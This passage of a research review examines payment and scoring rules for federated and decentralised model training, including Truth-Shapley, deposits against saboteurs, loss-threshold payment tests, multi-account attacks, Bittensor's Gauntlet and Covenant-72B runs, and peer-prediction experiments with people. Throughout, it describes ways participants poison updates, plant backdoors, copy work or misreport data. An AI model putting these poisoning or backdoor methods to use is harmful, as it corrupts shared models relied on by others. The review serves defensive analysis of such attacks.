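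The Cramér–von Mises loss without a prior might need even less. If the payer sent out the feature values of T, each participant could reply with one share per feature, or 768 numbers in the text experiment. The limit of 1/(6n) on the gain from lying would still hold, since its proof allows for a participant that knows T and even the true distribution. But T is somebody's record, and sending out its features could reveal its contents.

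Under the Bayesian reward, participants can add noise to protect their records if the agreed model includes that noise. Adding the agreed amount then maximises the expected reward, while undeclared noise lowers it. The Cramér–von Mises loss has no way to declare noise, so participants would all need to add the same level of noise, as they do under a distance charge.

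## Participants who gain by misreporting and saboteurs who accept the loss

To find out what each part of a dataset is worth, the payer may ask participants to train extra models on selected parts of their data, but it can't see whether they use the parts it named. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a participant can train the real model honestly but misreport during the scoring to get a higher score for the same data.

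Misreporting during scoring doesn't harm the finished model, which is complete before scoring starts. But the other participants lose money if the payer divides a fixed sum according to score, and the payer may choose the wrong data for its next model. The payer can avoid this by recombining the updates it already holds, as Ji and colleagues do, because participants then submit nothing new. However, the payer can't tell from one update per participant which part of a dataset was useful.

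### Scores that leave nothing to gain

Zheng and colleagues study linear scores, which are weighted sums of the results that different groups of data achieve:

score of i = sum over groups S of [ weight of S for participant i × result of S ]

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value have this form. So do Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value, which also average marginal contributions but weight small and large groups differently.

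A participant can influence the result of any group whose model it helps to train. Zheng and colleagues prove that honest scoring is its best reply under a linear score exactly when two conditions hold:

- Models trained on only part of its data have no weight, either in its own score or in the others' total.
- Models trained on all its data never have negative weight in its own score or positive weight in the others' total.

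Under these conditions, a participant can only gain by making the models trained on its full dataset as good as possible. (As printed, the theorem also forbids any weight on groups that contain none of the participant's data. That would rule out the authors' own remedy, so the conditions presumably apply only to groups in which the participant takes part.)

The proof assumes that the participant believes its full, real dataset gives the best results. The paper argues that a participant with better data would have used it in the real training, where it would have earned more. So "truthful" here means using the same data for scoring as for training. A participant who labels every scan at random for both meets that definition, and loses pay only if the random labels lower the score.

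### How Truth-Shapley works

Truth-Shapley, the remedy, calculates Shapley values in two steps. Suppose participant A has old scans and new scans, participant B has one set, and the models reach these gains in accuracy:

| Data used | Gain |
|---|---|
| A's old scans | 12 |
| A's new scans | 10 |
| All A's scans | 20 |
| B's scans | 10 |
| A's old scans and B's | 18 |
| A's new scans and B's | 16 |
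| Everything | 24 |

An ordinary Shapley value that treats the three sets as separate players gives A 17.3 in total. That total depends partly on models trained on only some of A's scans, and A helps to train all of them.

Truth-Shapley first treats each participant's whole dataset as one player, which gives A a score of 17 and B a score of 7. Calculating these scores requires only one extra model that uses A's data. That model is trained on all of A's scans and no one else's, and A wants it to do well.

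The second step divides A's 17 between its two sets. The first step would have given A 10 if it had brought only the old scans and 8 if it had brought only the new ones. The old scans add 10 if they come first and 9 if they come second, so their value is the average, 9.5. The new scans get the remaining 7.5. A could still shift value from one set to the other by misreporting, but its total would stay at 17.

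A payer that only needs to pay participants can stop after the first step, which is the ordinary Shapley value with each participant counted once. Leave-one-out also meets the conditions if it removes whole participants, because the model subtracted in each participant's score is trained without that participant's data. But the proof covers only one participant acting alone. Two who pool their pay may gain by misreporting even if neither would gain separately, because a model with positive weight in one's score can have a larger negative weight in the other's.

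### What the experiments showed

Zheng and colleagues tested five scores on seven tasks involving tables, images and text, with three methods of federated training. Three participants held between 9 and 11 blocks of non-IID data among them, and one misreported. The averages were:

| Score | Change in the misreporter's score | Change in the others' total |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, by block | +77% | −90% |
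| Leave-one-out, by block | +97% | 0% |
| Beta Shapley | +85% | −35% |
| Banzhaf | +51% | −71% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% |

These are symmetric percentages, which usually divide the change by the average of the old and new scores. By that definition, a 77% rise takes a score from 100 to about 225.

The zeros for Truth-Shapley follow from the design of the test. The simulated participant misreported only where the weights gave it a reason to, which they never did under Truth-Shapley. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra but does not test whether real participants hold the beliefs the proof requires.

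The inflated scores also led the payer to choose worse data. When it kept the blocks with above-average Shapley values, misreporting made the resulting model 8.3% worse on average. When everyone was honest, Truth-Shapley selected blocks about as well as the ordinary Shapley value did. Truth-Shapley averaged 66.1 against 67.5 when the payer kept above-average blocks, and the two methods were within 0.1 of each other under the other two selection rules.

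Truth-Shapley still takes a lot of computation. The number of models grows roughly as 2^(N + M), for N participants with at most M blocks each. With ten participants and ten blocks each, that is about a million models, compared with 2^100 for a Shapley value over all 100 blocks.

Participants can raise their scores without good data in other ways. In *ACE*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) report that a participant ranked last of ten rose to second, while the model's accuracy never fell more than 1.4 points below that of an honest run in any of their tests. Participants can also misreport their costs. In *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) show that paying data owners by leave-one-out or Shapley value doesn't make them report their costs truthfully, and propose payment rules from auction theory instead.

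### How large a deposit has to be

Zheng and colleagues assume that no participant wants to damage the finished model, since a worse model leaves less money to share. That assumption doesn't hold for a competitor that earns more when the model fails. It may accept losing its pay, so the payer needs to make it risk more than that, for example by taking a deposit.

Let P be the pay, D the deposit, G the saboteur's outside gain and q the probability that the payer catches it. An honest participant gets P and its deposit back. A saboteur that is caught loses both, so its expected utility is

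G + (1 − q) × P − q × D

Honesty is better if

q × (P + D) > G

If a participant gains 1,000 by misreporting, the detection rate is 50% and the pay is 100, the deposit must exceed 1,900, which is nineteen times the pay.

This assumes that the saboteur keeps its outside gain even when caught. If the payer tests each update before using it and throws out any that fail, a caught saboteur does no damage and gets no outside gain. The condition is then q × (P + D) > (1 − q) × G, which requires a smaller deposit.

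| Detection rate | Deposit if the damage is done anyway | Deposit if detection prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,011 | 11 |
| 50% | 1,900 | 900 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 8,900 |

Early detection helps enormously when the test is good and hardly at all when it is poor.

Honest participants also risk losing their deposits. Suppose the test wrongly fails 5% of honest updates and catches 50% of bad ones. If a bad update does its damage even when caught, deterring a participant who gains 1,000 from that damage requires pay and deposit together to exceed 1,000 / 0.45, or about 2,222. An honest participant then loses 111 on average to false alarms, more than its pay of 100, and would do better to stay away. If detection prevents the damage, the required total falls to 1,111 and an honest participant keeps about 44 on average, before its costs.

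The payer could raise the pay and reduce the deposit by the same amount, since only their sum matters for deterrence, but it would then have to pay everyone the higher rate. It also has to guess G. Even if it guesses correctly, few phone owners would deposit 1,900 for a job that pays 100.

### Payment for passing a test

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* relies on withheld pay alone. In its game, each participant is privately either benevolent or malicious, and in each round it sends either an honest update or a poisoned one. The server knows what share of participants is malicious but not which ones they are. (The payment rule doesn't use this share.)

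The server tests each participant's model on 200 clean examples that it keeps private. If the loss is below 2.5, the server pays the participant 10 and includes the update in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the update. Taking part costs the participant 2 either way.

An honest participant that passes with probability p earns 10p − 2 on average, which is positive if p is above 20%. According to the proof, a poisoned update almost always fails, so its sender loses 2 and would have done better to stay out.

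The proof includes only pay and costs, so its malicious participants gain nothing from the damage they do. If a saboteur does have an outside gain from the damage, the deposit condition applies with D = 0. If the test catches 99% of bad updates and discarding them prevents the damage, a saboteur is deterred only if its gain is below 990 per round. The limit falls to 90 if the test catches 90%.

The experiments divided MNIST and FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, among 100 participants with non-IID data. The attackers changed every label to the next class. After 40 rounds, the models had these accuracies:

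| Data and share of attackers | Plain averaging | Krum | Payment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| FashionMNIST, 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| FashionMNIST, 50% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 80.7% |

Krum's 0.3% is far below the 10% expected from guessing. A model that had learned the attackers' labels would score about that low, so Krum was probably selecting their updates.

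The high accuracy in the last column comes from the filter, not the payments. The simulated attackers flipped their labels whatever they earned, so a server that discarded the same updates and paid nobody would have got the same model. Honest participants made an average profit of 7.6 to 7.8 per round out of a possible 8, so about 96% to 98% of their updates passed the filter. The server's reported total spending, about 31,000, equals this profit multiplied by all 100 participants and 40 rounds, so it doesn't show what the attackers earned.

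The loss threshold of 2.5 is also very generous. A model that gives each of ten classes a 10% chance has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and passes. Training on completely random labels produces a model little better than this, so a participant who did so could collect full pay unless the network memorised the labels and failed the test. A participant could also return the model it received without training it. Once the shared model is reasonably good, the returned copy passes, and the participant earns 10 instead of 8 because it saves the cost of taking part.

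The paper suggests adaptive thresholds as future work. A threshold that falls as the model improves would exclude the random guesser, but not the participant that returns a good model unchanged. To exclude that participant, the payer would have to measure whether each update improves the model.

### Damage that the average conceals

Suppose a participant labels all its 7s as 1s. Its model gives the right answer a probability of 97% on every other digit but only 0.1% on 7s. The loss is about 0.03 on each of the other digits and 6.9 on a 7. If a tenth of the test images are 7s, the average loss is

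0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 6.9 ≈ 0.72

The participant passes easily and receives full pay for a model that almost never recognises a 7. The mechanism therefore doesn't reliably penalise errors confined to one class, even though the test set contains examples of that class.

A separate limit for each digit would catch this participant. The server has only about 20 test images of each digit, which is enough to notice a complete failure but not a slight decline. The limit would also exclude an honest participant that had never seen a 7. The payer would therefore need to allow for missing digits, perhaps by letting participants declare them and not applying their updates to the parameters for those digits.

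Some damage doesn't show up in any class average. A backdoor makes a model fail only on inputs with a particular feature, for example by classifying green cars as birds. If the test set has no green cars, checking accuracy alone has almost no chance of catching the saboteur, and the deposit needed to deter the attack becomes impossibly large. The paper leaves backdoors to future work.

### One participant with several accounts

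A participant may also register more than once. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which A and B produce a model worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts and the model needs all three datasets, each account gets 1/3, so A receives 2/3 for the same data.

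They prove that no payment rule can both pay exact Shapley values to the accounts it sees and guarantee that splitting never pays. When n participants are all essential and one splits into k accounts, its pay is multiplied by

nk / (n + k − 1)

A cost for each extra account limits the problem. If the model in the example is worth 1,000, a second account brings A another 167 and a third brings 83. A cost of 100 per extra account would stop A at two accounts, and a cost of 170 would remove A's reason to split at all.

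Burnat and Davidson also propose grouping copies and near-copies of the same examples, scoring each group once and dividing its value among the accounts that submitted it. They tested this with eight participants and artificial data. The table shows the factor by which using three accounts multiplied one participant's pay.

| What the accounts held | Ordinary Shapley | Similar data grouped | Real owners known |
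|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts of its data | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Separate parts plus copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping similar submissions removes the profit from copying, but it does nothing about a participant who divides data among several accounts without overlap, because the parts don't resemble one another. Only evidence about who owns the accounts can address that.

In the same tests, a participant with noisy labels earned 57% of the Shapley pay it would have received for honest participation. The researchers didn't combine noisy labels with extra accounts, but if the two effects multiplied, a participant with three accounts would earn about 91% of the honest amount. A penalty that looks adequate for one account may therefore be too small for a participant that can open several.

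Grouping can also go wrong if the payer sets the similarity threshold badly. A loose threshold merged data from unrelated participants and raised the profit on a clean split from 1.60 to 1.84. Thresholds of 0.90 and above made near-copies unprofitable on photographs, but on news articles the thresholds that worked were 0.90 and below. A more basic obstacle in federated learning is that the method compares individual examples, which the payer doesn't have. Participants could send fingerprints of their data, but the payer would have to trust those as well.

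Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call the same practice a "shell company attack" and propose a way of valuing groups that resists it. Burnat and Davidson note that this method covers splitting a fixed dataset, but not adding altered copies. The Banzhaf value, which averages marginal contributions differently, may also help. Under it, the clean split reduced the participant's pay by 7%. But Banzhaf values don't add up to the model's total worth, and rescaling them to fit a budget can make splitting profitable again.

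Pejo points out that splitting into several accounts may harm the model as well as the budget, because every participant has the same reason to do it. The extra accounts can also create a false majority under peer prediction.

A deposit works better against a saboteur with multiple accounts if the payer charges it for each account. Suppose a saboteur submits one bad update from each of ten accounts, and the payer has an independent 90% chance of detecting each one. The saboteur has a 65% chance of getting at least one update through, but loses nine deposits on average. The payer must hold each deposit until it has tested that account's update.

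Identity checks don't prevent collusion between separate firms. Two firms that secretly agree to share their earnings can send exactly the same updates as two firms with no such agreement, and a scoring rule can't use those updates to distinguish the two pairs. A contract can forbid these agreements, but the payer would need other evidence to enforce it.

A saboteur may also want to reduce its rivals' pay. When Sim and colleagues used Beta Shapley to give more weight to small groups of participants, one participant's altered data had less effect on the others' rewards. That protects honest participants, but it may also give more credit for duplicated data.

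### When the payer has to limit the damage itself

Deterrence fails when a participant's outside gain is larger than anything they can lose, when the payer can't detect the damage, or when the payer can't trace an account to someone it can penalise. The server then has to use robust aggregation, which limits how far bad updates can move the model, regardless of the senders' motives.

Suppose 100 participants have equal weight. Under plain averaging, an update 100 times the usual length can move the model as far as all the others combined. If the server first shortens any longer update to the usual length, one account can supply no more than about 1% of the movement. Someone with 30 accounts could still supply 30%, so the server needs identity checks here as well.

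Even if the server shortens long updates, a participant that labels its 7s as 1s can send misleading updates of ordinary length in every round, and their effect may build up. The server can also filter updates, but most filters need an honest majority of participants or a clean test set, and a test set reveals only the errors that its examples cover. If a particular error would be dangerous, such as missing one rare disease, the payer should test the finished model for that error before using it, and keep earlier versions so that it can undo any damage.

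Filtering can hide a harmful update from the contribution scores, so the payer should fine participants whose updates are rejected, as the Bayesian mechanism does, but only if honest updates are rarely rejected. Otherwise a clinic with unusual patients loses its deposit, while a well-funded saboteur accepts the same loss.

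## What happened when people were paid: live training runs and laboratory experiments

Researchers simulated the participants in nearly all the experiments described so far. They decided in advance who would cheat and how, then calculated what each participant would earn. Even for the circuit-board test, which used cameras from a real production line, the researchers didn't report whether rewards changed what anyone did. Experiments like these can show how much a rule would pay for bad data, but not how people would respond.

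The best evidence on how people respond to payment comes from two other settings. In one, strangers on the internet trained language models together for a digital currency. In the other, online workers played peer-prediction games for cash.

### Gauntlet: paying strangers to train a language model

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for computing work. It is divided into "subnets", each with its own task and scoring rule, where "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, a scoring system they used on Bittensor to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join without approval or identification. Participants trained the model on public web text and sent in updates over 20,000 rounds.

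The validator does the payer's job of measuring updates. It applies one participant's update to the current model and calculates

loss score = loss before the update − loss after the update

on a random sample of the training text. It takes a smaller step than in the real training, because a single update is noisier than an average of many and a full step is more likely to make the loss worse.

The validator had time to test only five participants per round. A participant's loss score varied a lot between rounds even when its behaviour didn't change, but the ranking within a round was more consistent. Gauntlet therefore treats each test as a match between the five and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A participant that usually beats the others rises in the ratings.

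Updates are visible to everyone on the network, so a participant could skip training and submit a copy of someone else's. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of text in every round. The validator checks whether the update lowers the loss more on that portion than on other text, as it should if the participant trained on it. The result, +1 or −1, goes into a running average:

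new average = γ × old average + (1 − γ) × result

where γ sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose honest updates pass this check 80% of the time. Their average settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update should pass about half the time, so its average settles around zero. Gauntlet multiplies the average by the rating to get a participant's overall score, so a copier scores close to zero even if it copies an excellent update.

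The validator also runs faster checks on a larger group of participants. A participant fails if its update is missing, late or in the wrong format, or if its copy of the model is more than about three steps out of date. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to 24% of its earlier value.

Gauntlet sets payments by subtracting the lowest score in the group from everyone's, squaring the results and dividing the money in proportion. A participant whose score is 10 above the lowest earns four times as much as one whose score is 5 above it. This should discourage people from spreading their hardware over several accounts, since one account 10 above the lowest earns about twice as much as two accounts 5 above it combined. However, someone with two accounts could train a single update on the text assigned to both, then submit it twice. Both copies might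 pass the check and earn a high rating. Lidin and colleagues don't report a test of this.

Only the 15 participants with the highest scores contributed to the model in each round, with equal weight. The system rescaled their updates to the same length so that nobody could dominate the average with an oversized update. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may still go undetected, and that a participant with a good record can get one bad update into the model before their score falls.

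The run provides some evidence that participants responded to the payments. The standard training script processed about 400,000 word pieces per participant per round, but participants were free to do more. In the first half of the run, the model improved faster than a comparison model trained with 15 participants' worth of text at the standard rate. Lidin and colleagues infer that participants processed extra text or improved their settings, but they couldn't measure how much text anyone used and had no comparison group working for a flat fee. By the end, the two models scored about the same on three standard tests.

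The paper doesn't report how many people took part or how many cheated. In a separate simulation with three participants, the rating system soon favoured one that trained on twice as much text and marked down one that was three rounds behind. None of the three sent a deliberately harmful update.

### Covenant-72B

The same group later used Gauntlet to train a model sixty times as large. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion word pieces. Participants could still join without approval, but each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are expensive data-centre hardware.

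The validator again compared each update's effect on assigned and unassigned text. An update passed if it lowered the loss by 0.020 on the participant's assigned text and 0.018 on random text, but the participant received a negative score if those figures were reversed.

At least 70 different accounts contributed to the model. Lidin and colleagues call this the minimum number of participants, because an account can change hands. But one person can hold several accounts, so the true number could be lower.

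On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, and 16.9 of those updates entered the model. The other 7.5, or 31%, went unused. Some were spares, since the system accepted at most 20 updates per round and aimed to attract slightly more participants than it needed so that it could quickly replace anyone who left. The limit can't explain the whole gap, because about three places per round stayed empty on average. Some rounds may have had too few participants, and in others the validator presumably rejected updates despite having room for them.

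Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out updates that seemed poor or dishonest, including suspected copies, but they don't give separate numbers for each kind. The 31% therefore can't be used to work out how many people tried to cheat or how many succeeded.

Whatever got through the filtering didn't ruin the model. It was compared on seven standard tests with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a conventional data centre on somewhat more text. It beat K2 on three tests and did slightly worse on four. This is a good result for an open network, but the payments, the filtering and the cost of the hardware may all have contributed to it.

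### Faked work and false data

Covenant-72B's organisers supplied the text that participants trained on, so the validator could test an update on exactly the data the participant should have used. A payer can't do this with a hospital's scans, because only the hospital has them.

The participants also had no labels to get wrong, because a language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and the text itself contains the answer. The main ways to save money were to skip the training, copy an update or process less text than the others. Processing less text is the closest equivalent to withholding data, and Gauntlet's simulation suggests it would lower a participant's rating.

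A check for copied or missing work wouldn't catch a hospital that trains on carelessly labelled scans. The loss score might, but only if the payer had correctly labelled scans of its own.

### Hoarded models and large stakes

An earlier training project on Bittensor shows how a payment rule can discourage cooperation. On Subnet 9, participants each trained a complete language model, and the rewards were "winner-takes-all". Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), who designed the subnet's replacement system, say in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this encouraged "model hoarding". They don't describe individual cases, but participants had a clear reason to hoard, since sharing a half-finished improvement earned them nothing and could help a rival win.

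The subnet had still produced models with up to 14 billion parameters, some of which outperformed established models. But every participant needed enough hardware for a whole model, and participants did not combine their work into a single, better model.

IOTA instead splits one model among the participants and pays each of them a fixed amount per unit of work. Validators pick a participant, repeat part of its computation and compare the results. Participants don't know when a validator is checking them, so they can't behave well only during checks. The drawback is that they have to follow the prescribed method exactly, whereas Gauntlet also rewards people who find a better one.

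Quinque and colleagues also describe a way to find cheats by sending training examples along random routes through the participants and checking whose routes end in high losses. They tested it on invented numbers, with a typical loss of 4.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a 10% higher loss whenever a route included a cheat. That increase of 0.45 is more than two standard deviations, so the cheats stood out clearly. Someone who raised the loss by only 1% would be much harder to find. The first release did not include the method.

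A broader study casts doubt on how closely Bittensor's payments followed performance. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 digital wallets on 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. They correlated wallets' rewards with their performance scores and with their stakes, the amounts of TAO they had locked up in the network. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means no such relation.

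| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miners, who do the work | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Validators, who score it | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 |

Lui and Sun conclude that miners' rewards depended heavily on stake and only weakly on quality. For validators, the link to stake is partly by design, since the payment formula includes their stake. But under the paper's formula for miners, a miner's pay depends on the validators' scores and stakes, not on the miner's own stake. High rewards may have led to large stakes, rather than the reverse, if miners who earned more TAO locked up more of it.

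The performance figures also may not reflect how useful a miner's work was, because they are "trust" ratings derived from the validators' judgements. The records cover many kinds of tasks and end before Covenant-72B, so they don't measure how well Gauntlet rewarded good updates in that run.

Concentration of stake is a more direct concern, because validators with more stake have more influence over what miners earn. On a typical subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority. If a few large validators agreed to report false scores, Gauntlet could pay the wrong people even if it tested updates perfectly.

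Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, a company that also builds decentralised AI, propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile. They calculate that it would then take about 20% of wallets to form a majority, instead of 1% to 2%. This assumes that large holders keep their stake where it is, but they could get round the limit by splitting it among several wallets, much as a participant can raise its Shapley pay by opening extra accounts.

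### Peer prediction with human players

Peer prediction has been tested on people more than the other payment rules have, though in much simpler tasks than federated learning. The first controlled online experiment gave discouraging results. For *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited 1,988 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play a game based on Halloween.

In each round, a group of children visits one of two houses, chosen at random. At one house 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, and at the other 70% are M&M's. Each player privately receives a sweet from the house and reports which kind it was. In the first version, three players stayed together for 20 rounds, and each player's payment depended on its own report and that of another player picked at random:

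| | Other player reports M&M's | Other player reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player reports M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player reports gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Players received their average payment over all rounds, plus a dollar for taking part. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium here. A player who gets M&M's and expects the others to be honest can expect about $0.92 for reporting them truthfully and $0.67 for lying. But players earn more if everyone always reports M&M's ($1.50) than if everyone is honest ($0.91 on average).

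The players worked this out even though they could not talk to each other. The share of groups in which everyone always reported M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% by the end. Only 5% of groups ended with everyone reporting honestly.

Gao and colleagues then changed the payments to make this kind of agreement less attractive. They also had each worker play alone for a flat fee of $0.90 per round.

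| Payment | Groups honest at the end | Players honest throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | 5% | About 15% |
| Agreeing on either sweet pays the same | Under 4% | Not given |
| Four players; if all agree, each gains by switching | 0% | 20% |
| Four players; if all agree, each earns only $0.15 | 0% | 16% |
| Flat fee | Played alone | About 67% |

Far more players were honest under the flat fee than under any version of peer prediction. Part of the difference may be because flat-fee players played alone and couldn't see or learn from other people's reports. Honesty also took no extra effort, since players only had to report a sweet that was already on their screen. Someone who labels scans for a flat fee, by contrast, can save time by guessing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that peer prediction may work better when honest answers take more effort than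 strategic ones.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that the players saw only the payments. Nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium, although a real payer would have good reason to tell them.

The payment rule was also an early one that didn't subtract agreement expected by chance. Under the later multi-task rule, with rounds as tasks, honest players would have scored 0.125 on average, the difference between their 63% agreement in the same round and 50.5% agreement across unrelated rounds. Players who always reported M&M's would have scored zero.

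That would make the favourite strategy in the first version worthless, but it might not make people honest. In the last four-player version, each player earned $0.15 if everyone reported the same sweet, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty, but no group settled on honesty. The players used a mixture of other strategies and earned $0.57 on average.

Another reason to take the result seriously is that the players stayed in fixed groups, just as hospitals in a cross-silo project meet the same partners in every round. Those hospitals have much more opportunity to learn which choices earn the most than the owner of a phone that joins only once, with random strangers.

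### Experiments in which payments helped

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 rules for rewarding answers that nobody can check. Lehmann found that the evidence on whether these rules make people more truthful is limited and generally weak, although several experiments in the review had better results than the Halloween game.

The most relevant experiment is a test of "peer betting" by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, because participants had to work to get good information. They had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles the experimenters had picked. They could draw marbles from the correct box to improve their guess, but each draw required an extra, unpaid task. Some participants received a flat fee, some received money for a correct guess, and some placed bets whose value depended on other people's answers.

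People did the most extra work when the payment depended on the correct answer. The peer-betting group did less, but significantly more than the flat-fee group, and extra work led to better guesses. The experimenters fully explained the payments without hinting that honesty was the best strategy. These results support Gao and colleagues' suggestion that such payments are more useful when honest work takes effort. In a separate study, however, a very similar rule, the Bayesian market, made answers no more truthful than a flat fee did.

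Karger and colleagues found a similar benefit in a trial with 1,284 people, who each made ten forecasts. One group received a flat fee, another earned more for accurate forecasts, and a third earned more for matching the forecasts of a separate team of experts. The third group was significantly more accurate than the flat-fee group and about as accurate as the group paid for accuracy. But people in the third group could not collude with the experts and probably thought the experts' forecasts were close to the truth. Paying people to match others' forecasts might work less well among participants who score each other and have no reason to think their peers know better.

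Two studies used peer prediction in ordinary work, one with students grading each other in a real class and the other with online workers reporting information about themselves. Both found slight but significant improvements in the data. Lehmann notes that it isn't clear whether the people in either study understood the payment rule.

Mandal and colleagues tested a version of Correlated Agreement, the rule that counts commonly paired labels as matches, alongside ordinary accuracy payments in a forecasting experiment on Mechanical Turk. Lehmann points out that every group's forecasts were worse than random guesses, and that the experiment compared people's answers with those from an earlier tournament instead of with each other's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the rule would stop participants from coordinating.

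In other experiments, what people heard about the payments may have mattered more than the payments themselves. Frank and colleagues asked people to toss coins and roll dice, and paid them more for reporting heads or high numbers. Telling them that an algorithm could detect truthful answers reduced exaggeration, and showing them their scores after each report added little.

Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised, including some that didn't exist. In one experiment, they gave people scores after each answer without telling them that honesty would pay. People claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, so the scores alone seem to have had some effect. In most of their experiments, though, they also told participants that truthful answers would earn the most.

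Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds better evidence for it than for any of the payment rules. The promise may be false, because under most of these rules honesty pays best only if other people are honest too. It would probably be less persuasive in federated learning among a few large firms, whose engineers could calculate what a dishonest update would earn.
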